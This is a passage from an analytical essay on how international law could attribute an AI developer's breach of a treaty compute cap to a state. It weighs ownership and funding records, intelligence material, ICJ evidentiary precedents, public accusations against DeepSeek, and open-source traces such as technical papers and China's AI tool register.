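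Contracts can also transfer control without transferring shares. In a common Chinese arrangement, the registered shareholders sign agreements that give another company the profits and the right to make decisions. Shanghai Kehui, a member of DeepSeek's new partnership, has this kind of link with the travel company Ctrip, according to 杨. A share register would not reveal the link. Similarly, a government could lend a developer money on condition that a ministry approve its largest training runs. The ministry would then have considerable power over the developer, even though its look-through stake would be zero.

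Nominees are harder to detect. A nominee appears on the register as the owner but has privately agreed to hold the shares for someone else. The ownership chain then seems to end with a private person, and the investigator has no obvious reason to keep looking. Bank records might reveal the arrangement by showing who paid for the shares or where the dividends went, but company registries do not hold those records.

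Some registries, such as Delaware's, where many American companies are incorporated, do not publish lists of shareholders. Barboza writes that China provides "some of the world's most detailed corporate ownership records". He sells access to them, but the comparison is fair. An outside investigator may therefore find it easier to trace the owners of a private Chinese developer than those of a private American one.

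Filings can also be wrong. *Unpacking Linkages Between the Chinese State and Private Firms*, a review by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes likely errors in China's official industrial survey. Companies report their own level of state ownership, and some do not update it after a restructuring.

DeepSeek may have more detailed records of who is behind its investors than any registry or commercial database, if it kept the results of its checks. 陈 reports that Liang's team insisted on checking the real identities of the investors behind every fund in the first round, and 杨 describes a would-be investor in the second round whom DeepSeek rejected after seeing the list of names. These checks matter because the investment chains are long. One fund in the second round contains money from thirteen listed companies, and some industrial investors had to join a fund before the fund could join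 the partnership.

### State money and what its records could show

A government can support a developer without owning any of it. Records of that support may be more useful evidence than a share register because they sometimes name a project. They are more useful when the support is closely tied to the training run.

Government guidance funds, which Chinese authorities set up to steer state and private capital into chosen industries, are the largest channel for state funding in China. Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* puts their committed capital at 7.7 trillion yuan, about $1.1 trillion, at the end of 2024. That figure is what investors promised rather than what they paid in, and it includes infrastructure funds. Nearly a quarter of guidance fund capital went to AI-related firms between 2000 and 2023.

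Luong (2024), in *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition*, told a US congressional commission that the Chinese government typically puts up 20 to 30 per cent of a fund's fundraising target and seeks the rest from outside investors. Many of these supposedly private investors are state-owned companies and state banks, so an investigator also has to trace the fund's investors.

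Officials who launch a national fund seldom choose the companies that receive its money. Wang describes a national venture capital fund of 100 billion yuan, set up in 2025, which finances regional funds. The regional funds finance smaller funds, which private venture capitalists usually run. A minister who approved the national fund may never have heard of a developer that received some of its money. Each layer makes it harder for an accuser to argue that the investment came with an instruction from senior officials.

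The investment contract is the document to look for, because it sets out what the state asked for in return. Local officials often require companies to bring business or investment back to the area, but a clause that obliges a developer to open an office in the province has no bearing on the computing cap. A requirement to train a model of a given size by a given date might amount to an instruction to exceed the cap, if the model could not be trained within it.

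A fund may also have leverage after it has invested. Wang reports that more than 80 per cent of Chinese venture and private equity deals contain a redemption clause, which requires the company to buy back the investor's stake if it misses a target such as a stock market listing. In about two-thirds of those deals the founder is personally liable. A state-backed fund could threaten to ruin a founder who refused a request. But private funds use the same clause to get their money back, so the clause alone does not prove that the state directed a training run. The accuser would also need a message or a witness connecting the threat to the run.

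Some developers can refuse investors' demands. DeepSeek operated for years without outside investors, and when it sought them, they wanted more shares than it was offering. People close to the second round told 杨 that investors who asked for better terms found they could not negotiate, and that participants received little information about the company. An investor with so little leverage and information would struggle to direct the company.

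Cheng and Lim report that Shenzhen set aside up to 500 million yuan a year for researching and training AI models. A developer applying for such money may have to describe the model it plans to train and the computing power it will need. If the application described a run above the cap and an official approved it, the file would show that the city knew about the run and chose to help pay for it. That would be strong evidence that the government had failed to supervise the developer, but weaker evidence of state direction, since the company had proposed the run itself.

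Publicly funded computing is more directly linked to the breach because it provides the means of committing it. Cheng and Lim cite rules in Guizhou province for computing vouchers, which help companies pay for time in data centres. A voucher may record only that a company received a discount. If the developer used a state-run data centre, the operator would know how many chips the developer used and for how long, and an official may have had to approve an unusually large booking. Records of officials supervising the run would help prove effective control, but records of an ordinary rental would not.

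Procurement contracts show what a government wanted to buy. Luong describes a 2020 contract under which the Chinese company 4Paradigm was to supply the People's Liberation Army with software for decision-making and for teams of humans and machines. Such a contract makes the army a customer, but the supplier normally decides how to make the product. An accuser would have a better argument if the specification demanded a capability that no developer could achieve within the cap. The government could reply that it expected the supplier to obey the law or turn down the work, and a judge would want to know whether officials had discussed the problem.

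### Why ownership and funding do not prove state direction

According to the International Law Commission's commentary on Article 8, a state is not responsible for a company's conduct merely because it founded or owns the company, since the law treats the two as separate. The state can be responsible if the company exercises governmental authority, or if the state uses its ownership or control "specifically in order to achieve a particular result".

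The commentary relies on decisions of the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal, which heard claims arising from the Iranian revolution. In *SEDCO*, a state-owned Iranian oil company had taken an American firm's property. The tribunal did not attribute the seizure to Iran on the basis of ownership, because nobody had proved that the government had used its ownership to direct the seizure. According to the commentary, the state did use its control of a company in *Foremost Tehran*, to have dividends withheld from American shareholders.

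Proof of complete ownership was not enough in *SEDCO*, so 18 per cent of Moonshot or 5 per cent of DeepSeek is not enough either. Unlike some laws and contracts, Article 8 does not presume control once a shareholding passes a fixed percentage.

In *Nicaragua*, the Court also held that American funding did not make the contras' abuses acts of the United States. It noted that the contras kept fighting after Congress stopped authorising military aid in October 1984. It concluded that American help had been crucial to them but that the evidence did not prove complete dependence.

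Investigators can ask whether a developer could find other investors, rent chips elsewhere and complete the run if the government withdrew its money. DeepSeek almost certainly could, given how many investors it turned away. A smaller developer that trained its model in a state data centre on a state grant might not have been able to start. Dependence on the state would show that the government could impose its wishes, but not that it did so for this run.

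Links to the state are also too common among Chinese companies to show which ones take its orders. According to CSIS, Chang-Tai Hsieh and colleagues searched registration records for joint ventures between private owners and the state, and found that 78 per cent of China's thousand largest private owners had a direct or indirect connection of this kind. CSIS notes that an indirect connection does not mean the party-state directly controls the company. The number of state-linked firms also depends heavily on the definition. An official count for 2017 lists about 133,000 wholly state-owned companies, while Hsieh and colleagues' broadest measure for 2019 includes 3.6 million state-connected firms.

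Showing that a developer has state investors would be weak evidence of state direction, because most large private businesses in the country have them, including those that have never received a secret order. The evidence would be stronger if the connection were unusual, for example if a new state investor bought in shortly before the run and demanded a seat on the committee that approves computing budgets.

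Cheng and Lim argue that board seats, small stakes and founders' positions in political bodies make companies more responsive to the state's priorities, and that companies align themselves "not through formal instruction, but through internalized awareness of political expectations". A founder might exceed the cap because the leadership had called for faster progress and the founder expected to be rewarded for delivering it. The government would have influenced the decision, perhaps deliberately. But without instructions, direction or control, the decision would still be the company's own, so a government that wanted to avoid responsibility would have good reason to hint at what it wanted instead of ordering it.

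Ownership records are still useful for deciding where to look next. According to Cheng and Lim, a China Mobile subsidiary bought shares in iFlytek, a speech recognition company, and gained the right to nominate a director to a committee that advises on strategy, large investments and research priorities. If iFlytek exceeded a treaty's cap, investigators would know which committee's minutes to request and which director to interview. Party committees inside companies are another possible channel for state direction, but a share register would not show what they discussed.

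### The same questions for American developers

American developers have state customers and state investors too. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each. If one of those companies later exceeded a treaty's cap with a training run, a rival government would no doubt point to its contract. The contract would prove that the Pentagon was a customer, but not that it had ordered or supervised the run. An agreement to adapt an existing model for military planning, for example, would have little to do with training a new one.

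The US government can also give companies orders. The Defense Production Act allows the president to require companies to accept contracts needed for national defence and to put them ahead of other work. An order under that law to train a model above the cap would be an instruction in the ordinary sense, so the accuser would hardly need the ownership records. However, the accuser would have difficulty obtaining the order if the government had classified it.

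State shareholdings in American technology companies have also become more common. In August 2025 the US government agreed to take about 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel, without a board seat, and to vote with the board on most matters. If an AI developer sold the government a stake on the same terms, the look-through calculation would put state ownership at about 10 per cent, but the developer's board would in practice decide how the government cast most of its votes. An investigator who would not call that US government control should be equally cautious about treating China Mobile's non-voting 1.3 per cent stake in DeepSeek as Chinese state control.

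Some of the state investors are foreign. The sovereign wealth funds of Qatar and Singapore invested in Anthropic's September 2025 funding round, and MGX, a state-backed Abu Dhabi investor, joined an OpenAI round in 2024. If minority stakes were enough for attribution, a single training run in Texas could count as an act of several governments, including some that did not know about it beforehand.

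## Intelligence material

A government that secretly orders a company to break a treaty will probably give the order in a phone call, a message or a meeting, rather than record it in a grant file or a shareholders' agreement. An accuser who wants direct evidence therefore needs an intercepted communication, a witness or a leaked document. Intelligence services collect all three but are reluctant to disclose them.

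An intercept can come very close to proving an instruction. If an agency recorded a deputy minister telling a developer's chief executive to continue a training run past the cap, a judge who accepted the recording would know who gave the order, who received it and what it covered. Before accepting it, the judge would ask how the agency identified the voices, whether the recording is complete and whether the translation is accurate. Because convincing synthetic voices are easy to make, the agency would also have to show where the file came from.

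A human source can explain what a recording leaves out, such as whether the chief executive felt free to refuse. But the source may be mistaken, want money or asylum, or be repeating a colleague's story. Peter Tomka, a former president of the ICJ, and Proulx explain in *The Evidentiary Practice of the World Court* (2015) that the Court has no rule against second-hand testimony but gives it little or no weight. A leaked directive may be a forgery, or a genuine draft that nobody sent.

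### What disclosure costs

Playing a recording in court reveals to the other government which phone or network the accuser is monitoring. That government will stop using it, and the accuser may lose its warning of the next illegal training run. A human source who is exposed may be imprisoned or killed. Even a leaked document can expose its source if only a few officials received it.

Intelligence agencies tend to withhold the date, the exact wording and the source's job, details a judge needs to test the evidence. Without them, the judge has to trust one of the parties to the dispute. In its 2007 *Bosnia* judgment, the International Court of Justice said that the weight of evidence depends on who supplied it, how they produced it and what kind of statement it contains. An anonymous summary from the accuser's own intelligence service is weak on the first two points.

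Withholding details of the intelligence also makes it harder for the accused government to defend itself. If it learns only that a reliable source described a meeting in the spring, it cannot use the minister's diary to show that he was abroad on the day of the meeting.

Intelligence analysts also work to a different standard from judges. They advise governments that have to decide before all the facts are in, so a probable answer is useful. In the US intelligence community's drafting rules, "likely" means a probability of roughly 55 to 80 per cent. "Moderate confidence" means the information is plausible and credibly sourced but not corroborated enough for a higher rating. An assessment that a ministry "likely" ordered the run might satisfy the balance of probabilities if the judges could examine its basis. It could not meet a "fully conclusive" standard, because the analysts would be admitting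 a substantial chance of error.

### Ways to use secret evidence

The easiest option is to submit a declassified summary, which protects the source but carries little weight with judges. In *Armed Activities*, according to Tomka and Proulx, the Court gave no weight to a UN Secretary-General's report on whether Uganda had created a Congolese rebel group, noting that the report relied on second-hand accounts. A summary by the accusing state's own agency would also be second-hand, and the agency would have an interest in the outcome.

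The accuser could instead ask for a closed session. The ICJ can exclude the public from a hearing, and it heard some witnesses in private in *Croatia v. Serbia*. The evidence keeps most of its weight because both sides can question the witness. But the accused government's lawyers stay in the room, so a closed session doesn't hide the evidence from the government that the source has most reason to fear.

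The accuser cannot show a transcript to the judges alone, because the parties file their evidence with their written pleadings, where the opponent can read it. A late document normally needs the opponent's consent or the Court's permission. In a 2012 case over islands and maritime boundaries, the Court refused to let Nicaragua use two documents from the judges' folders, because Nicaragua had not filed them earlier and they were not part of a readily available publication.

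Sharing the material with an inspectorate lets someone outside the accusing government examine it. The inspectors can question the agency that supplied it and use the answers to decide which data centre to visit or which engineer to interview. The criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had a similar arrangement under its Rule 70. Governments could give the prosecutor confidential information solely to help generate new evidence, and the prosecutor could not disclose it without their consent. The prosecutor then had to prove the case with the new evidence. If the inspectors find no new evidence, they have only an allegation that they may not be free to show the accused.

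The accuser can also use intelligence only to find public evidence. If an intercept reveals a new building, the accuser can publish satellite images of the building without mentioning the intercept. The evidence loses no weight, because anyone can check the images. This method works well for proving that a data centre exists, but much less well for proving that the state gave an order, because a phone call between two people may leave no public trace.

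### Iraq, Iran and Flight MH17

On 5 February 2003 the US Secretary of State, Colin Powell, tried to persuade the UN Security Council that Iraq was hiding banned weapons from inspectors. He played recordings of Iraqi officers, showed satellite photographs and described what defectors and other sources had told American or allied intelligence services. He made an unusually large amount of intelligence public, and much of it was wrong.

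The recordings of Iraqi officers that Colin Powell played to the UN Security Council in 2003 were real, but the officers' meaning was open to dispute. In one recording, an officer mentioned forbidden ammunition and a message about scrap areas and abandoned areas. Powell told the Council that the message was an order to clean out those areas and make sure nothing was there. In the State Department's own translation, the order was only to inspect them. An order to inspect is consistent with a government trying to comply with its disarmament obligations, so Powell's version made the officer sound much guiltier.

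The American claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories rested heavily on an Iraqi engineer codenamed Curveball. German intelligence controlled access to him, and American analysts worked mostly from German reports of what he had said. The UN Security Council could not question him either. After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country and found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and no mobile laboratories of the kind he described. In 2011 he told *The Guardian* that he had made the story up.

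The presentation did not persuade the Council. France, Russia and China wanted inspections to continue, and in March the United States and its allies withdrew a draft resolution they had hoped would support military action. Hans Blix, the chief weapons inspector, had told the Council in February that the movement of munitions at one photographed site could just as easily have been routine.

Inspectors were able to test another allegation because they received the documents behind it. The United States gave the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programmes, documents about a supposed Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger. IAEA experts compared them with genuine correspondence from Niger, and in March 2003 the agency's director told the Security Council that they were not authentic. Nobody could make this comparison while governments were only summarising the allegation.

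The IAEA had more difficulty with documents about Iran. From 2005 the United States and other countries showed the agency material on what it called the "alleged studies", which covered uranium conversion, high explosives and the redesign of a missile's nose cone. Iran called the documents forgeries. It accepted that some of the information in them was accurate, but said the activities were civilian or involved conventional weapons.

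Some countries that supplied the documents did not let the IAEA give Iran copies. Iran could complain, with some justification, that it had to disprove documents it could not examine. In 2009 the IAEA's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, urged those countries to agree on ways to share more, because the restriction was delaying the agency's work.

The IAEA compared the documents with information from more than ten countries, procurement records, interviews, and what its own inspectors knew. In 2011 it called the information credible overall. In its final assessment, in December 2015, it concluded that Iran had made a coordinated effort relevant to developing a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003, and that this work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of certain skills. Reaching that conclusion took about ten years, even though the IAEA did not have to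 show that a private company was working for the state, which an AI treaty body would have to do.

Intercepted calls were more useful as evidence after a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine on 17 July 2014, killing all 298 people on board. Ukraine's security service had been recording the phone calls of Russian-backed separatists and began publishing them almost immediately. In some calls, separatists discussed the arrival and movement of a Buk, a mobile anti-aircraft missile system. Russia said the recordings were fabricated. One of the accused, Oleg Pulatov, said through his lawyers that he and others had talked about a Buk to mislead anyone listening.

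An international investigation team led by the Netherlands compared the calls with phone mast data and with photographs and videos of the launcher on the road. This let a Dutch court check what the speakers said against evidence other than the wiretaps. In November 2022, the court convicted three men in their absence. It acquitted Pulatov because prosecutors had not proved that he contributed to the use of the missile. The Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, separately found against Russia in 2025.

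In the MH17 case, the United States gave investigators a memorandum on the launch site, based on satellite intelligence, but did not release the images. It let a Dutch counter-terrorism prosecutor see the secret material behind the memorandum, who could then confirm that the material supported it. The defence could not see the material, so the court was asked to trust the prosecutor instead of the American government.

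Even with hours of recordings, the investigators could not establish who had made the decision at the top. In February 2023 they reported strong indications that President Putin had personally approved supplying the system to the separatists, but concluded that the evidence was not complete and conclusive. In one call, the speakers said that a decision on military support had to wait for a man who was then at a summit in France, as Putin was. An accuser in an AI case could face a similar problem, with recordings of managers arranging chips and power for an illegal training run but only a passing reference to the minister who wanted it.

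### Public accusations against DeepSeek

Since April 2025, US officials and legislators have accused DeepSeek of serving the Chinese state or its military. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party made the first detailed accusation. According to HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report*, the committee found that DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to a company the US government has designated a Chinese military company. It also found that DeepSeek slants its answers towards party propaganda, as Chinese law requires. CyberScoop quotes the committee as calling DeepSeek's website and app a "direct channel for foreign intelligence gathering".

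The claim about data rested partly on DeepSeek's public privacy statements. The claim about propaganda is the closest to an allegation of state instruction, but a general law on what chatbots may tell users is very different from an order to one company to carry out a particular training run.

In June 2025 a senior State Department official, speaking anonymously, told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations, beyond letting them use its openly available models. The official also said DeepSeek shared user information with the surveillance authorities, had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to evade US export controls on chips, and appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the Chinese military and related bodies. In the version of the report carried by the Taipei Times (2025), Reuters could not verify the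 procurement data, and the official would not say whether DeepSeek had succeeded in evading the controls. DeepSeek did not answer questions about privacy or chips, and two Chinese ministries did not respond to a request for comment.

If the official was right, DeepSeek was helping the state, but Article 8 requires evidence that the state was directing it. Although a company can follow an instruction willingly, the official did not describe one.

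Later accusations concerned distillation, training one model on another's outputs. In an April 2026 memo quoted in PC Gamer's *White House claim that China is 'engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns'*, the White House said it "has information" that foreign entities, mainly in China, were distilling American models on an industrial scale. The Chinese embassy called this "pure slander". OpenAI and Anthropic had already accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of large distillation campaigns, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

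In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI went further. Their report *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) accused DeepSeek and five other developers of extracting billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, "likely with Chinese government awareness". It listed the American models and the skills that DeepSeek had allegedly copied. But its summary and its account of DeepSeek's campaign did not explain why the agencies thought the government probably knew.

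Outsiders can at least check the published list, and part of it cannot be right as written. The agencies dated DeepSeek's distillation to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of that September. The error may only be careless drafting, and it does not show that the distillation never happened. A lawyer for the accused would still use it to question the parts that nobody outside the agencies can check.

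Even if proved, the agencies' claim that the government knew about the conduct would also not establish state direction, because a state can know what a company is doing without ordering it. That knowledge would matter more to a claim that the government had failed to supervise the developers. Beijing called the accusations "groundless" and spoke of double standards, according to AFP's *China Says US Accusations of AI Theft Are 'Groundless'* (2026).

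In October the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published an order telling civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) quotes the department's description of DeepSeek as "a foreign, privately-owned company". DHS was mainly concerned that Chinese law gives the authorities wide powers to obtain data held by private companies. The order's footnotes cite DeepSeek's privacy policy, a House committee report and a private firm's analysis of the iPhone app. These sources concern what the Chinese government could obtain from DeepSeek. They may justify keeping official data off the service, but they do not show that the government told DeepSeek to do anything. A foreign ministry spokesperson replied that China opposed "overstretching the concept of national security". Neither the published notice nor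 the TechCrunch report that Bot Mutiny cites included a statement from DeepSeek.

Two House committees published Chinese military purchasing records in November. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes a July notice that specified DeepSeek for a training range where military personnel would practise "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". In May, the military had asked for comments on a project to run models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax on an internal network without internet access.

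These notices are better evidence than an anonymous briefing because they are dated and describe a product. But they show only what the military wanted to buy. Anyone can download and run DeepSeek's open-weight models, so the army could use one without DeepSeek's help or knowledge. Airbnb told the same inquiry that it ran customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on computers in the United States and had no commercial agreement with a Chinese developer.

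The committees' most suggestive finding concerned another developer, Zhipu. They reported that people associated with a military cyber intelligence unit had visited the company's headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. From this they inferred, with "moderate confidence", that the unit had a line of communication to Zhipu, but they did not say what the visitors discussed. An accuser would need to know that, because the visitors might have been buying software, asking for user data or giving orders.

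None of these accusations concerns a government order to DeepSeek for a specific act. Some of the officials may have stronger evidence that they have not released, and diplomacy also affects what they disclose. *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026) reported that the White House held back from blacklisting the company to avoid raising tensions with China. The absence of a formal accusation is therefore a poor sign that a government lacks evidence. The published material does not prove a government order, just as a Chinese agency would not prove an American order by accusing an American developer of acting with Washington's likely awareness and publishing the Pentagon's tenders in support.

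### Evidence gathered unlawfully

Agencies sometimes break the law to obtain secret evidence. The leading case is again *Corfu Channel*. After the explosions in October 1946, Britain told Albania it would sweep the channel for mines, but Albania refused to allow this in its territorial waters. The Royal Navy swept the channel anyway in November, with an aircraft carrier and cruisers standing by and a French officer observing. The minesweepers cut 22 mines loose, and the navy sent two to Malta for examination.

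Britain argued that it had to secure the evidence before the minelayers or the Albanian authorities could remove it. The International Court of Justice rejected this argument and called the right that Britain claimed "the manifestation of a policy of force". It added that only the most powerful states would be able to use such a right, and that the right could pervert international justice. The Court declared that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty.

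The court nevertheless relied on the mines from Britain's sweep as evidence. Examining them helped show that the minefield was recent, which supported the finding that Albania must have known about it. The court later ordered Albania to pay Britain about £844,000 in compensation. Britain's only penalty for the sweep was the court's declaration that it had violated Albania's sovereignty.

The judgment does not guarantee that the Court will admit unlawfully obtained evidence. Tomka and Proulx point out that Albania had not objected to the admission of the mines, and they accept that the Court may exclude such evidence. Still, the Court has never laid down a general rule against it. If an accuser hacked a ministry's mail server and found the order for a training run, the judges would probably consider the order and treat the hacking as a separate wrong. The parties might also dispute whether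 the hacking was unlawful, since states disagree about how far international law restricts spying.

Outside a court, each state decides for itself whether to use illegally obtained evidence. In the 2025 report on cyber attribution, Chinese and European scholars disagree about whether a state may do so. The Chinese scholars argue from good faith that states should in principle not accept such evidence or base a public accusation on it. They also think that a unilateral response based on such an accusation should not count as lawful. The European scholars think that a state must answer for collecting evidence unlawfully, but that its accusation and countermeasures can still be lawful if it has blamed the right government.

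If the hacked order is genuine, the European scholars among Chen and colleagues hold that the accuser may take countermeasures but owes the other state a remedy for the hack. The Chinese scholars hold that the countermeasures are unlawful even though the ministry did order the breach. Their rule would discourage break-ins and limit the advantage of countries with large intelligence services, an advantage that also worried the Court in 1949. It would also protect a government that had broken the treaty and hidden the proof well. The European position is closer to how the Court treated the mines, and it leaves an accuser some chance of proving a secret order.

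An inspectorate can rely less on intelligence material by treating it as a lead to evidence it can collect itself. In January 2018 Israeli agents took a large part of Iran's nuclear archive from a warehouse in Tehran, and Israel shared copies with the IAEA. The agency later asked to visit sites that the archive reportedly mentioned, and its inspectors found traces of processed uranium that Iran had not explained. Iran could dismiss the stolen files as forgeries more easily than it could dismiss samples the inspectors had collected themselves.

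### Whether an accuser must publish its evidence

International law does not clearly require a state to publish the evidence behind an accusation. Chen and colleagues looked at the countries that have set out how international law applies to cyber operations and found that none accepts a legal duty to disclose such evidence. The UN governmental experts who reported on hacking in 2015 agreed that accusations against states "should be substantiated". Russia has said that states should not publicly blame another state without supplying technical evidence, while Germany says disclosure can make an accusation more transparent and more widely accepted.

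The Chinese scholars are more worried about secrecy than their European colleagues. They warn that accusing a state without disclosing the evidence makes mistakes more likely, and that a mistake could lead to countermeasures or force against an innocent country. They also concede that a false accusation may not be a wrongful act if no such response follows, even though it damages reputations. A government can therefore make a weak accusation at little legal risk if it takes no further action.

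How much intelligence a government needs to disclose depends on what it wants to do. The law behind the DeepSeek order allows the US government to use secret material, and the council that recommends such orders reviews both public and non-public information, according to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025). Using secret material is defensible when deciding which software civil servants may use, because a government can decline to buy a product without proving that another state broke international law. A government that suspended its own treaty obligations in response to another state's alleged secret order to a company would need proof of attribution. Its allies would probably ask to see the evidence before joining in, even if no rule obliged it to publish any.

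## Open sources and reports by outside investigators

An accuser can protect its intelligence sources by building its case on open-source evidence, which is information anyone can lawfully obtain. A large AI project needs land, power, chips and staff, and a developer is unlikely to obtain them all without leaving public traces. Most of those traces concern the training run itself, and few show whether a government directed it.

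### What a directed project might leave in public

| Public trace | Bearing on the breach | Bearing on state direction |
|---|---|---|
| Government tender | Some, if the specification calls for a model that no one could train within the cap | Some, if it names the developer and the run; otherwise it shows only a customer |
| Job advertisement | Slight; it may mention the size of the chip cluster | Usually none; slight if the job includes reporting to a ministry |
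| Technical paper | Strong, if it gives the model's size and the amount of training data | Usually none, though the acknowledgements may name a state grant |
| Algorithm registration | Slight; it shows that a product existed by a certain date | Usually none; it shows that a regulator knew about the product |
| Satellite images of a data centre | Some; they help to estimate how much computing the site could do | Usually none |
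| Official's speech | Usually none | Slight if it encourages developers; strong if the official admits giving an order |

Technical papers are the best public evidence of a breach because they can contain the numbers needed to calculate the computing. A common rule of thumb multiplies the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) by the number of tokens in the training data, and then by six. DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model, from December 2024, gives 37 billion parameters in use for each token and 14.8 trillion tokens:

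6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

DeepSeek also reports that training took about 2.8 million chip-hours. At their peak 16-bit speed, the chips could have performed about 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations in that time, so they would have run at roughly a third of their peak, which is realistic. The two figures are consistent, but both come from DeepSeek, and a developer that had knowingly broken a treaty would be unlikely to publish accurate ones.

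Investigators can use satellite images to estimate a site's computing capacity without relying on the developer's honesty. Suppose the cooling equipment on a roof suggests a supply of 100 megawatts. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, the building could run about 70,000 chips. If each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations per second and works at 40 per cent of that speed, the site could do about 2.2 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. But the developer may have used the building to answer customers' questions with an existing model, and images of the roof would look much the same.

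Political speeches are easy to mistake for proof of state direction. In February 2025 Premier Li Qiang urged China's state-owned enterprises to spend more on AI and experiment with generative tools, according to Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek*, a study of official registration data. Several large enterprises responded with new projects. But the premier was asking state-owned companies for more AI in general, so the speech would not prove that the state instructed a private developer to carry out a particular training run. Similarly, President Trump announced OpenAI's Stargate data centre project at the White House in January 2025, but a president can promote a company's plans without having ordered them.

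### China's register of AI tools

China requires companies to register with its internet regulator any AI tool that could significantly affect the public, and the regulator publishes the entries. Trivium China, a research firm, combined two official lists and counted 3,739 registered tools in April 2025. Each entry gives a name, an owner, a province, an approval date and sometimes a short description. The United States has no equivalent register, so an outsider can find more official information about a small Chinese chatbot than about many American ones.

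Trivium China classed about 834 of the tools, or 22 per cent, as belonging to owners with ties to the state. The register does not record those ties, so the firm added them by running names through Chinese state databases in batches and checking only a sample. It warns that some are probably wrong. It also used DeepSeek's model to sort the tools by industry. Its figures contain at least one error, since it credits the three state-owned telecoms companies with 75 tools but lists 41, 38 and 6, which add up to 85.

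The definition of a tie matters more than these errors. It covers companies wholly owned by the state, university companies, state media and any company in which a state fund holds shares alongside private investors. DeepSeek had no outside investors in April 2025, but the national fund's 0.28 per cent stake would now meet the definition. Trivium China lists Huawei and ByteDance as private and accepts that others would disagree. It also cautions that affiliation does not necessarily mean the state controls the company or the tool.

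The entries still help identify the right company. They show that the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research body, and its affiliates had registered at least 30 tools, some jointly with technology companies. If one of those joint projects broke a cap, investigators would know which partners to question. Company announcements can add details missing from the register. State media reported that the oil company PetroChina had built its registered model with help from China Mobile, Huawei and iFlytek, so the name on an entry may not belong to the company that did most of the engineering.

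However, the register mostly covers tools that the public can use. A model that a developer trained in secret and kept for its own researchers, or handed to the army, would probably not appear. The entries also don't show how much computing power a developer used, where it trained the model or who paid. DeepSeek had only three entries, while the internet company NetEase had 37 for its many spin-off apps, so the number of registrations is a poor guide to who might be near a cap. In Ningxia, a company that registered a chatbot to answer questions about government-held social security records counts as private, even though its work depends on the state.

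Registration could support a claim that the government failed to supervise a developer. If the regulator approved a product and the developer's paper showed that the underlying model exceeded the cap, the government could hardly deny that it had a chance to notice. Approval of a finished product is much weaker evidence that anyone in government ordered the training.

### How the ICJ weighs public material

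The ICJ admits almost any evidence and then decides how much weight to give it. In *Nicaragua* (1986), the judges said press reports could support other evidence but could not normally prove a fact alone. They warned that many reports of the same event may come from a single source, in which case together they carry no more weight than that source.

This warning applies to much of what the public knows about AI companies. If twenty outlets repeat one anonymous official's claim that a ministry ordered a training run, the accuser still has only one source. Consistent coverage can count for more when many reporters saw the events for themselves. In its 1980 judgment on the seizure of the US embassy in Tehran, the Court relied partly on press and broadcast reports, which agreed about events that were public knowledge and that Iran had not denied. Reporters could observe the occupation of the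 embassy directly, which they cannot do with a minister's private instruction.

The Court gives particular weight to officials' statements that are unfavourable to their own state, because people rarely invent facts that harm their own side. If a minister boasted on television that he had told the developer to ignore the cap, that would be close to an admission. The same claim from the developer's chief executive would be less convincing, since blaming the government might reduce the company's penalty.

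Even an unfavourable official statement may not be an admission. In *Bosnia v. Serbia* (2007), Bosnia relied on a June 2005 declaration in which the government in Belgrade condemned the Srebrenica killings and those who had ordered them. The Court held that the declaration was political and that the government had not meant to accept legal responsibility. A government that expressed regret over "our companies' excesses" after an illegal training run could make the same argument.

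The declaration followed the broadcast of a video in which members of a unit called the Scorpions killed six Bosnian Muslims in July 1995. The footage showed the killers' faces, but the Court could not find, on the documents before it, that the unit was an organ of Serbia at the time. Film of engineers starting a prohibited run could likewise identify them without proving that they acted for a state.

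In *Armed Activities* (2005), the Court preferred evidence from the time of the events and from people with direct knowledge. It was wary of material that a party had prepared for the case or that came from a single source. It gave special attention to testimony that experienced judges had tested by cross-examination. The Porter Commission, an inquiry that Uganda itself had set up under a British judge, had taken testimony this way, and the Court relied on several of its findings about looting by Ugandan soldiers.

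UN reports that agreed with other credible sources helped prove killings by those soldiers. But the Court did not explain how it had checked whether the reports were independent of each other. A UN mission and a human rights group may have interviewed the same villagers, so agreement between them can look like stronger confirmation than it is. The Court gave no weight to a second-hand UN report on Uganda's role in creating a rebel group. Investigators can more easily find witnesses to attacks than people who know about a government's arrangements with its allies.

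Findings by another court carry the most weight. In *Bosnia*, the ICJ treated the Yugoslavia tribunal's factual findings at trial as highly persuasive unless they had been overturned on appeal, since defendants had been able to challenge the witnesses. The ICJ also gave considerable authority to the UN Secretary-General's 1999 report on Srebrenica because it was carefully prepared, drew on a wide range of sources and had independent authors.

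No international criminal court tries people for exceeding a computing cap. The nearest substitute might be a domestic trial over smuggled chips or false export papers, if the defendants contested the evidence and the court was independent. Such a trial could establish who bought the chips and where they went, but prosecutors would not need to prove who ordered the training.

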